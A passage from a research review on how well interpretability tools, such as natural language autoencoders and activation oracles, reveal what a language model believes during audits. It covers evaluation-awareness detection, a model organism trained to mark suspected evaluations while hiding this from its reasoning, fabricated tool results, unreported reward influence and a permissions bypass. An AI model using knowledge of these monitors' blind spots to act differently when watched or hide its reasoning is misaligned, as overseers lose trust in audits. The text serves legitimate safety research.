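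For the second test, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. One chemistry question originally began "You have prepared an unknown organic compound" and ended with four lettered options. The new version began "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab" and mentioned the options in passing. The awareness rate was the same or lower on all eleven evaluations. This is weaker evidence than eleven successes out of eleven would normally be, because ties counted as successes and evaluations with rates that started near zero had almost no room to fall. Several of the differences were also within the noise.

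The third test used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to push it towards or away from a concept. The vectors came from contrasting a prompt that said the model was being tested with a matched prompt. On each of six evaluations, steering towards testing raised the awareness rate and steering away from it lowered the rate, even on benchmarks where the model never mentioned a test. The researchers also checked whether the rate changed with steering strength, using nine alignment evaluations from an earlier audit that had increased the strength of steering away from testing in steps. The rate started near zero on six of these and fell steadily on the other three as the steering got stronger.

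One result went against the method. In an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected suspicion. The researchers point out that the 50 sampled tokens could easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand. But when they looked at the tokens right next to such remarks, the NLA's explanations still didn't mention a test. This is one of the few cases with good evidence that the suspicion was present and the NLA missed it.

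### Belief, format or topic

Šekrst and Geld's objection applies to all three tests, because the state that changed may have represented artificial wording or benchmark formatting rather than a belief about being tested. It is a good objection to the realism edits. Rewriting the chemistry question removed its exam wording and lettered options, and added a user with a laboratory and a reason for asking. Any of these changes could have lowered the rate. For well-known benchmarks, rewriting may also have stopped the model from recognising a question it had seen in training. The edits also needed a control that should have no effect, such as prompts that Claude reworded but kept just as artificial.

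The grader's criteria strengthen the objection, because excerpts such as "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness. Such explanations describe the prompt's format. A model that recognises a benchmark has good reason to conclude that it is being tested, but the explanation doesn't show that it drew that conclusion.

The measure can also respond to the topic of a conversation. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were about designing evaluations, so the explanations could accurately mention evaluations even if the model did not represent itself as being evaluated.

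The steering results are harder to explain as a response to format, since the two prompts behind each vector were matched and presumably looked alike. But the researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. If steering was still on when they saved the activations, the NLA may have described the added vector. That would show that the NLA can detect the concept of testing when it is added, but it would be little evidence of what the NLA had detected in the unsteered transcripts.

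A better test would vary a prompt's layout and the clues about its purpose independently. The same chemistry question could appear as an exam item and as a chemist's message, each with and without a detail that gives away a staged scenario, such as an impossible date. If the explanations track only layout, they would report suspicion for the exam item whether or not the date was wrong. If they track suspicion, they should report it in both layouts when the date is wrong, provided the target noticed. The clue shouldn't contain words such as "test", because the explainer could pick them up from the text. A well-disguised test may also fool the target, in which case an explanation that reports no suspicion would be correct, so knowing the prompt's true purpose isn't enough to judge the explanation.

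How much the distinction matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. If Opus 4.6 behaves better whenever it sees a benchmark's layout, its benchmark results will be misleading whether or not it believes it is being tested. But an auditor who claims that a model suspected a trap and chose to behave well because of it needs evidence of that suspicion.

### A model that marks its own suspicion

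Donnelly and colleagues tried to address the lack of ground truth by training a model organism. This version of Qwen3.5-27B is supposed to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose X100 models print § when they believe they are being evaluated. The model began doing the same, but it also discussed the symbol and the possibility of a test at length. The researchers therefore had another language model edit those discussions out of its reasoning, and trained it to prefer the edited versions. Afterwards it rarely mentioned evaluations, except on capability benchmarks, where it still said it recognised test questions in up to 20 per cent of cases.

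To check what § stands for, they told the model it was an X100 and varied what else the system prompt said about the situation. The table shows how often (%) the model printed § on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HarmBench (harmful requests) and WildChat (real conversations).

| The system prompt adds | MMLU | HarmBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| This is an evaluation | 99.9 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
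| This is not an evaluation | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| This is deployment | 98.3 | 3.3 | 7.6 |

The first three rows come close to the two-by-two design. With no information about the situation, the model relies on the prompt's appearance and marks exam questions but few harmful requests. On MMLU and HarmBench, a statement about the situation almost completely overrides the effect of layout. A detector of exam layouts wouldn't respond to such a statement, so the symbol is better evidence of a judgement about evaluation than the first probe's output was.

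The last row complicates this, because telling the model that it is deployed hardly changes anything, even on exam questions. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that a deployed model can still be evaluated, which is true. But the model could also have learned a shallower rule that responds to the word "evaluation" in the system prompt and otherwise goes by layout. Its training may have encouraged it to rely on layout, because the researchers kept only benchmark examples with the symbol and WildChat examples without it.

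They then tested whether interpretability tools could predict the symbol from activations saved before the model printed it. They built all the tools on the original Qwen model, so the tools contained no information about what § meant. The tools were ten linear probes, an activation oracle and the Jacobian Lens, but no NLA. They asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The Jacobian Lens turns an activation into scores for words by approximating the rest of the network by its average effect.

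The tools did best just before the model began its reasoning. The table gives the AUC of each tool's best version at that point (guessing would give 0.5). BBH is a set of reasoning problems, and EvalAwareBench and Triggers are prompts designed for studying evaluation awareness.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Oracle | Oracle without its training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 | 0.431 |
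| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 | 0.196 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 | 0.294 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 | 0.362 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the tools is reliable, and the results are weaker than the medians suggest. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, so the BBH scores are not evidence that a tool detected awareness. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle. The researchers also picked the oracle's best version by its scores on these same four sets, which tends to inflate its results.

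The AUC of 0.294 in the last column is well below chance, which means that the untrained copy tended to answer "deployment" when the symbol was coming. Reversing its answers would give an AUC of 0.706 on EvalAwareBench, about the same as the trained oracle's. Training therefore seems to have corrected the direction of the answers without adding much information. An auditor of an ordinary model has no such symbol to check the answers against, so they couldn't detect a reversal this way.

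### From the model organism to ordinary models

These scores are not error rates for auditing Claude or any other ordinary model. The symbol reflects only one kind of recognition. Across 3,176 prompts, the model organism tended to print it where the original Qwen model wrote that a prompt looked like a test question. The organism was slightly less likely to print it where Qwen wrote that somebody might be probing its intentions.

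That could make a good tool score badly. On Triggers, the original model expressed suspicion about intent 27 per cent of the time, while the organism printed the symbol on 4.8 per cent of prompts. If the organism still has such suspicions but doesn't mark them, a tool that correctly detected them would lose points. Safety audits depend heavily on this kind of suspicion. In the scenarios most like the blackmail test, the organism printed the symbol in under 1 per cent of cases, even when told it was being evaluated.

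In other ways the organism should be easier to read than an ordinary model. It relies on conspicuous cues, and it has to prepare a visible symbol, which gives a tool more to detect. Poor results under these conditions are a reason to doubt the oracle's answers about evaluation awareness elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about NLAs, which still need to be tested on this model.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used known states that arise with less special training. They gave Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the tasks where it reliably invented a result without admitting it. NLA explanations of the invented passages sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". The false-positive rate was about 1 per cent on transcripts without fabrication, which are a useful negative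 control. However, a reader of the transcript can also see that the tool failed and a result appeared anyway, so the test still needs a text-only baseline.

### Planting a concept and asking for its name

Researchers can create a known answer without training a new target by adding a concept's vector to the existing target's activations. To build the vector, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) takes a model's activation on "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracts the average activation for 100 unrelated words. The vectors it built for 500 concepts pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.032. Similarity between vectors should therefore seldom cause an explainer to confuse one planted concept with another.

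An explainer may miss a concept because the vector doesn't carry it, so it helps to check the vector first. *Latent Introspection* used steering for this check. Adding the "cat" vector while the model was writing made it talk about cats. Bazzani and Mossing dropped xylophones from their experiment because the xylophone vector didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones.

They built vectors for 58 concepts from pairs of contrasting passages, and added them to Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 12 while it read 48 unrelated documents:

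h′ = h + α · m · v,

where v is the concept's vector scaled to length 1, m is the median length of an activation at that layer and α sets the strength. A judge then decided whether the NLA's explanation was noticeably about the concept. Because the documents have nothing to do with the concepts, text inversion can't produce the right answer. Varying α gives the graded changes that a stimulus-response test needs, and α = 0 gives a negative control.

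The NLA was trained on layer 24, but it named the planted concepts more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. An NLA that reads a single late layer can therefore miss a concept that is easier to detect in earlier layers. A version that received activations from 28 layers was more sensitive. Bazzani and Mossing expected this because those layers included the one where they had planted the concept.

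In one experiment, an NLA went through 50 extra rounds of training meant to reduce false claims, in which a judge rewarded accurate claims about the text and its likely continuations. Its claims about the text became more accurate, but it mentioned planted concepts less often. This makes sense, because planted concepts are deliberately absent from the text. The same training could make an NLA less likely to report a real suspicion that the target never puts into words.

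The wording of the auditor's prompt also matters. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tells the explainer that it will experience an intervention and has it complete the sentence "The target concept is:". This prompt is reasonable for labelling features, where there is always something to label. In an audit, it would produce a concept even when nobody had planted one, so the auditor would also need to run trials without a vector and allow the explainer to answer "none".

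An explainer may name the planted concept correctly because the injected vector steers its output, rather than because it recognised the concept as part of the target's state. Explainers are often copies of the target, so a vector that makes the target talk about cats may do the same to the explainer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that a model mentioned the injected concept more often as the injection got stronger, even when answering unrelated questions. An unrelated question can again serve as the control. If an oracle mentions cats when asked what language the text is in, its correct answers about the planted concept may also come from steering.

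Planted concepts are also simpler than most of what auditors look for. "Cat" is a topic, and the researchers choose how strongly to add it. A target's suspicion that the user is lying may be spread over several tokens and layers, and may be much weaker than the vectors used in these experiments. If an NLA misses a planted concept at a realistic strength, there is a gap in what it can detect. Naming the concept shows that the NLA can detect that vector at that strength, but it may still fail to distinguish between a target that is reading about tests and a target that suspects it is being tested.

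## Using the explanation to predict or change what the target does

A claim that an internal state helps produce an output implies predictions about the target's behaviour. For example, if a target behaves carefully because it suspects a test, it should become less careful when researchers remove the suspicion. Researchers can test such predictions by altering the state, or by checking whether the explanation helps someone predict how the target will respond to a different prompt.

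### Replacing Texas with California

The standard example comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a Texas feature by drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which. As Šekrst and Geld explain, the graph alone was only a hypothesis, because Haiku might have associated Dallas with Austin directly, in which case the Texas feature would have been active without affecting the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas feature with one for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

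The simplest explanation for the changed answer is that later layers looked up the capital of whichever state they were given. Damage to the model could have stopped it from saying "Austin", but is unlikely to have made it name the capital of California. A vector that only made Haiku talk about California could just as easily have produced "Los Angeles". A further check would be to ask for the state's largest city after the same replacement.

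The Texas and California features belong to a substitute model, a cross-layer transcoder, which researchers trained to imitate Haiku using components that people can inspect. Two models can give the same outputs by different mechanisms, so the substitute may misrepresent how Haiku works. But "Sacramento" was Haiku's own answer, and a badly wrong substitute would tend to predict effects that didn't occur. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the experiment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also note that each graph takes a lot of human work, which is why researchers want explainers that can produce such hypotheses with less work.

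### Editing an explanation and steering with the difference

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA both to suggest a hypothesis and to build the intervention that tested it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the line break already mentioned a rabbit repeatedly. The researchers then tried to change the ending:

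1. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited explanations into two activations.
3. They subtracted the first activation from the second, which gave a vector Δ representing the edit.
4. They added this vector to the target's real activation h, at the line break only:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖,

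where α sets the size of the addition relative to the length of the activation. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the steering succeeds roughly half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Their second experiment used a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula but almost always gave an even one with it, and never mentioned the reward. NLA explanations did mention that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of the token that closed the formula, averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at that token. This raised the share of odd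 answers more than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

But how often Opus gives even numbers depends on the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

### Did the explanation name a real plan?

One could interpret these results strongly, as showing that the NLA had found Opus's plan to write "rabbit" and its belief that even numbers would earn a reward, and that the edits changed both. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker interpretation of the second experiment, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the target responds as if that content were in the prompt. The experiment would then show that the target can use such information at that point, but not that it held a belief matching the original explanation.

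Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the first edit may only have made the target more likely to write "mouse". The poem supports this suspicion, because the target used "mouse", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", instead of another ending that fitted.

They also tried replacing the whole activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, possibly because the plan is mainly in another layer or spread over several tokens, or because the rebuilt activation was too inaccurate. On Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier research had located the planning. This is better evidence because the researchers didn't have to amplify the edit, but the replacement could also have worked by making a word more likely.

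The reward edit is harder to explain that way, since changing "reward" to "penalty" doesn't insert any word for an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take it as evidence of a belief that comes before the choice of number. But the user asked for odd numbers, and Opus gives them when there is no formula, so any vector that blocked the formula's effect would produce more odd answers. A random vector controls for general disturbance, but it may interfere much less with the reward information than a vector built from words about rewards.

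Some further edits would help to separate these possibilities:

- Edit an invented claim. The explanation of the couplet also quotes a line about wearing a white jacket, which isn't in the prompt. Researchers could change "jacket" to "hat" and steer equally hard. If hats appear in the poem as readily as mice did, successful steering isn't evidence that the original claim was true.
- Delete the claim about the rabbit without replacing it. If there was a plan, the target should become less likely to write "rabbit" and more likely to use another rhyme, such as "habit".
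- Add the "mouse" vector to ordinary prose, where the target has no rhyme to plan. If mice turn up there too, the vector promotes the word.
- Start with a formula that penalises even numbers, and change "penalty" to "reward". Even answers would now go against the user's request, so merely disrupting the formula couldn't produce them.

Šekrst and Geld propose a routine version of the method, in which researchers edit each claim about a state's role. If the edit changes the reconstruction, they steer the target with the difference between the two reconstructions. This would identify claims that get no support from the reconstruction score. But without the edits to invented claims, a false claim could also pass if its wording happens to steer the target.

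### Arithmetic in a single pass

A forum post from June 2026, *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, included a comparison of this kind, though it mainly tested whether NLAs can reveal the intermediate steps when a model solves a maths problem in a single forward pass (one run through its layers, with no written working). The researchers used about 900 school competition problems and the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They took the activation at the last token before the answer and had Claude Opus 4.7 grade whether each explanation showed a plausible method, intermediate values and a coherent route to the target's output.

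One of the best explanations was for a problem asking for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). Gemma answered 2, and the explanation included the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer, plus some irrelevant material. Few explanations were this good. Gemma solved only 15 per cent of the problems, so many of its answers may have been guesses with no steps to report. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma solved 45. Even for these, the explanations contained some hints of reasoning but were rarely coherent. Across all 763 wrong answers, only two explanations gave a reasonably clear account of the mistake.

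The verbalizer could also have worked out the steps itself, by recovering the problem and the answer from the activation and filling in plausible steps between them. Filling in the steps is easier when the answer is right, which could be why explanations of right answers looked more coherent. However, many explanations described the problem so vaguely that the verbalizer might not have had enough information to solve it, though it may recover more of the problem than it writes down.

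A mismatch between the explanation and the target's answer is suggestive but can be hard to interpret. Gemma answered 2 when asked for the remainder when the 100th Fibonacci number is divided by 4. The explanation mentioned that the remainders repeat every six terms, which can be used to find the right answer, 3. Gemma may have known this pattern and then made a mistake, or the verbalizer may have supplied the pattern itself. The evidence was clearer for an activation oracle on Qwen3-8B. Given activations from the text of a problem, the oracle wrote out a solution even when the target had got the problem completely wrong.

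The reconstruction score doesn't settle the question either. The researchers thought that explanations with steps invented from the problem and the output could reconstruct the activations at least as well as the real explanations did. In a discussion below the post, they add that when they changed the key number in a problem, the Qwen NLA's reconstructions barely reflected the change. Training could therefore hardly have rewarded that NLA for naming the right number.

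The researchers also tried to correct Gemma's mistakes by editing explanations and steering the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. One problem asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. Gemma answered 561, which is the smallest Carmichael number, a special kind of composite number. The explanation suggested that Gemma was looking for a Carmichael number. When the researchers edited it to describe the actual task, Gemma answered correctly with 6.

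Edits to the explanations of other problems also corrected the answer to this one 17 per cent of the time, so the correction is weaker evidence than it looks that the explanation had found the cause. Across 65 promising candidates, a problem's own edit corrected the answer in 11 cases, and an edit from a randomly chosen other problem did so in 10. Almost any edit seems to have been enough to correct some of Gemma's mistakes. Opus 4.7 could also guess the Carmichael error from the problem and the wrong answer alone.

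A version of the knowledge mismatch test might show which model did the arithmetic. Researchers could train the target on an invented operation, such as doubling the first number and subtracting the second, without training the NLA on it. If the explanations still gave the right intermediate values, the NLA couldn't have computed them from the problem, although it might have inferred some of them from the answer.

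### Reporting an influence without its effect

An explanation can name everything involved in a decision without revealing which of those things changed the outcome. Sood tested this in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, a small self-published study of two released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. He asked each target the same opinion question with and without an influence, such as a user's stated preference or a claim that most people chose option C. He counted a target as swayed if its answer changed to the option the influence favoured.

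The NLA saw only the activation from the influenced run. Sood trained a simple classifier on the words in the NLA's explanations to predict the target's answer, the direction of the influence, and whether the influence had changed the answer. He tested the classifier on questions it hadn't seen. On one set of survey questions, it predicted the answer with an AUC of 0.992 and the direction of the influence with an AUC of 0.814. It was much worse at predicting whether the influence had changed the answer, as its AUCs for two kinds of influence show.

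| Evidence used to predict whether the answer changed | Person's stated preference | Claim about what most people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the NLA's explanation | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| The target's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| Probe on the activation | 0.683 | 0.859 |

The explanation was no more useful than the answer, which anyone can read in the transcript. The explanations predicted a changed answer much better on a second dataset, scoring 0.829 or more. But that dataset's 10,000 rows were variations on 32 statements, and the influence worked far more often there.

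Sood takes the probe's higher scores as evidence that the activation contained the missing information. The activation did contain useful information, but it may not have been a record of the influence taking effect. An uncertain target's answer is easier to change, so a probe could predict the change by detecting uncertainty. Whether the answer changed also depends on what the target would have said without the influence, which the target never computed in the influenced run.

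The classifier may also have missed something that a reader could work out. If the explanation shows that the influence favoured C and the target answered B, the influence didn't sway the target to C. A classifier that mostly adds up evidence from separate words is bad at this comparison, but the reader could also make it using the transcript.

To find out why the NLA didn't report the effect, Sood added a sentence to each explanation stating whether the influence had worked. The reconstruction was no better with a true sentence than with a false one, and both made it worse than an unrelated sentence did. This fits his suggestion that training never rewarded the NLA for reporting the effect, though the added sentence may also have been too unlike the NLA's usual style for the reconstructor to use.

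### CHIVE: predicting the effect of an edit

CHIVE tests the same kind of claim on a much larger scale. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a good explanation of a behaviour should help predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. All four researchers also worked on activation oracles, and three on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

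In one example, Gemma-3-27B explains a short function, randomNum(max, min), and gives the range of values returned by randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. If the parameter names caused the mistake, changing them should prevent it. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 when the parameters were called a and b.

CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, finds and investigates such cases automatically:

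1. The target answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them, and writes a yes-or-no question for counting it.
3. An agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. After each edit, the target answers another 30 times, and a separate model uses the yes-or-no question to measure how often the behaviour occurs.
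4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

The explanations can be wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues take the correct answers only from the measured effects. For each selected edit, they write a claim that the edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and drop claims in between. The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought those edits worth testing.

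They also removed claims with vague causes, with edits that changed several things at once, or with effects they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma, roughly half of them true. A predictor agent read the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. These predictors weren't allowed to change the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment. The table gives the AUC of each predictor.

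| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and the NLA and the sparse autoencoder made Gemini's predictions much worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result on Qwen3-8B, on a reasoning model and without the filters.

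The tools changed the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that mattered and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that didn't. If "this edit matters" counts as a "yes", d′ went from about 1.26 to 1.21. The NLA made Opus less likely to say "yes" but no better at telling the two kinds of edit apart.

In one case where the NLA helped, Gemma had wrongly described a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The explanations repeated that idea without mentioning the surrounding code, and the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake if the snippet appeared alone. In another case, Gemma filled in "xqc" as the name of a Twitch channel, having copied it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor decided that the default setting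 didn't matter, although it had correctly judged that it did when given only the transcript.

Explanations usually described both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. A judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Karvonen and colleagues checked the statements the judge flagged, which wouldn't reveal any it had missed. Sood's results give some reason to think a judge could miss some. He put an unusual word into every explanation of a swayed answer, and his judge picked out those explanations only 43 per cent of the time for one NLA and 70.5 per cent for the other, where guessing would give 50. But his judge did well when a sentence named the influence outright, which is closer to what Karvonen and colleagues were looking for.

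### Whether the tools, the agents or the task are to blame

The agents don't seem to be the main problem. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of queries and tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings, but found no benefit. On short transcripts, they also gave the predictor the NLA's explanation of every token, so it couldn't choose the wrong ones. Gemini's results show that agents differ in how easily irrelevant explanations mislead them, but the better agents gained nothing either.

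The task favours the transcript more than some audits would. Each edit changes something the predictor can already see, and each claim names the suspected cause, so a tool gets no credit for suggesting a cause that an auditor hadn't thought of. The predictors are also much more capable than the targets, and a transcript may be less revealing when the target is as capable as its auditor. The highest score a perfect explanation could reach is unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

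Karvonen and colleagues answer part of this objection by testing whether NLAs are needed to suggest causes. They described four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs, including the planned rhyme, but left out the causes. For each behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions and could have unintentionally included hints. Still, the result is a reason to ask a language model for its guesses before crediting an NLA with discovering a cause.

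The tools also have a limitation that better prompting may not fix. An NLA describes one activation at a time, whereas a cause relates something in the prompt to something in the output. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain that relation, or that current tools may fail to extract it. This could also explain why the same kinds of tool do better on models fine-tuned to hide something. A secret word stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can notice it without identifying any cause.

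Anthropic's safety assessments often use such tools to support claims about what a model believed. In a summary of the study for Anthropic's alignment blog, also called *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues give the example "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". They point out that this is reassuring only if it implies that the model wouldn't have bypassed the permissions if it hadn't seen doing so as legitimate. CHIVE's behaviours are simpler than these, and more sophisticated behaviour might have clearer internal representations, so the results don't rule out the tools working better there. But the team recommends treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive until the tools do better on cases that researchers can check.

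### Training models on the results

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict their own behaviour. They showed each model one of its own transcripts and a proposed edit, and trained it to answer whether the edit would change the behaviour. Each model was trained on roughly 40,000 claims.

Both improved substantially on new cases, including some from a different source of prompts, and came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They also got better at judging whether a hint in the prompt had changed their answer, although they hadn't trained on that task. When the hint was a user's opinion in a moral dispute, the untrained Qwen3-8B answered "yes" every time. After training, it answered "yes" in 82 per cent of the cases where the hint had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it hadn't. For Opus, the figures were 67 and 12 per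 cent.

To test whether these gains came from the models reading their own internals, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the gains don't show that the models had learned to do this. Belinda Li and colleagues had found an advantage in self-prediction with the same two models on the narrower task with hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that a model needs more training to use any private information about itself when the behaviour is so varied.

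Teaching the models to write explanations worked less well than teaching them to answer "yes" or "no". The larger model's accuracy at naming a hint as the cause of its answer rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but the smaller model's didn't improve. The researchers also gave the trained models' explanations of other behaviours to separate predictors. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the confident, specific claims in them about what would happen after an edit were often wrong.

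## What the auditor already knows

An audit can reach the right answer because a person or model involved in it had the answer from the start. An interpretability agent's training data may include papers about the target, and the judge that grades the agent's report may have been trained on the same papers. The researchers who set up the test also choose the prompts, the layer and the grading rules, usually while knowing what the target hides.

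### Six published circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that explains circuits. A circuit is a set of MLPs and attention heads that together perform one task inside a model. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. It performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the published account, some heads detect that John's name appears twice, others steer attention away from it, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end.

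Haklay and colleagues collected six circuits that people had already analysed, and built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain them again. The agent received 20 task prompts and worked on one component at a time. It could check which words a head attended to and which next words the component's output favoured. It could also patch in the component's output from a different prompt and measure the effect on the answer. After each round it wrote several hypotheses and chose the next experiments. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions. They compared the agent with a one-shot system, in which the same model received a fixed batch of results and wrote an explanation straight away.

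GPT-5, the judge, matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The table lists the circuits, and its last column gives the score for ignoring all evidence and assigning every component the most common role. That score follows from the sizes of the published groups.

| Task | Target | Components | Published groups | Score for the commonest role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
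| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
| Later year | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Contents of a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

Both systems looked competitive with the human analyses, although neither reliably matched them. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, despite making 14 tool calls per component on average. Haklay and colleagues think the score doesn't capture what the agent did better. For example, the agent checked whether a head that picks out recipients would also work with a company and its client. The one-shot system couldn't revise its first idea.

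The scoring is also lenient. The judge has to pick one of the published descriptions, and the later-year circuit has only two, one for its four MLPs and one for its eight heads. The agent knows which kind of component it is studying, so it could sort all twelve correctly without an experiment. Extra claims also don't lower the score. In its report on one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, the agent wrote that the head works only in human social situations and that this "makes evolutionary sense". The judge, GPT-5, could still match that report to the right description, since none of the others is closer.

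### Recall and informed guessing

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without giving it any tools. In the answer they print, Claude gave 16 of the 18 heads their published roles and wrongly added two heads to one of the groups. GPT-5 put only six heads in the right groups.

The agent's behaviour gave no sign that Claude remembered the circuit. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terms. It also misdescribed some heads, although it could list nearly all of them from memory. This may be because the recall question named the circuit, while the agent got example sentences and a head's number. Claude may not have connected the two, or its memory may have shaped its hypotheses without Claude saying so. Researchers can't tell which happened from the agent's silence, so they have to test for recall directly.

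The judge's memory is a separate problem. The agent's summary for the name mover begins with "Layer 9, Head 9". If GPT-5 received that label, it could have matched the summary from memory, regardless of its other content. Giving the judge the label with a meaningless description would be a simple check.

Guessing is harder to rule out. When asked about the circuit for recalling the contents of a box, Claude said every time that it didn't recognise the circuit, but it often described roughly the published mechanism, in which the model links each item to its box, finds the box in question and copies the item to the end. Anyone who knows how attention works might guess this, because the task allows few alternatives. Claude was less accurate about the details. In one answer, it suggested that the retrieval step in such circuits typically happens in layers 8 to 11, but the published heads that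 fetch the item are in layers 14 to 29. A judge that compares only descriptions of each component's role would miss that error.

### Mixing noise into the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the tool results for the IOI circuit. They shuffled each result at random and gave Claude a mixture:

(1 − α) × original + α × permuted.

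Claude sees the true result at α = 0 and only the shuffled one at α = 1. The experiment used seven values of α, three times each. As α increased, accuracy barely changed at first for both systems and fell clearly only above 0.7.

The flat stretch could mean that Claude was answering from memory and hardly needed the results. It could also mean that the results were still readable. In one prompt, head 9 in layer 9 put 0.81 of its attention on "Joseph", the right answer. Suppose that shuffling moves this weight to another word and leaves 0.01 on "Joseph". The mixtures would then look like this:

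| α | Weight on "Joseph" | Weight on the other word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
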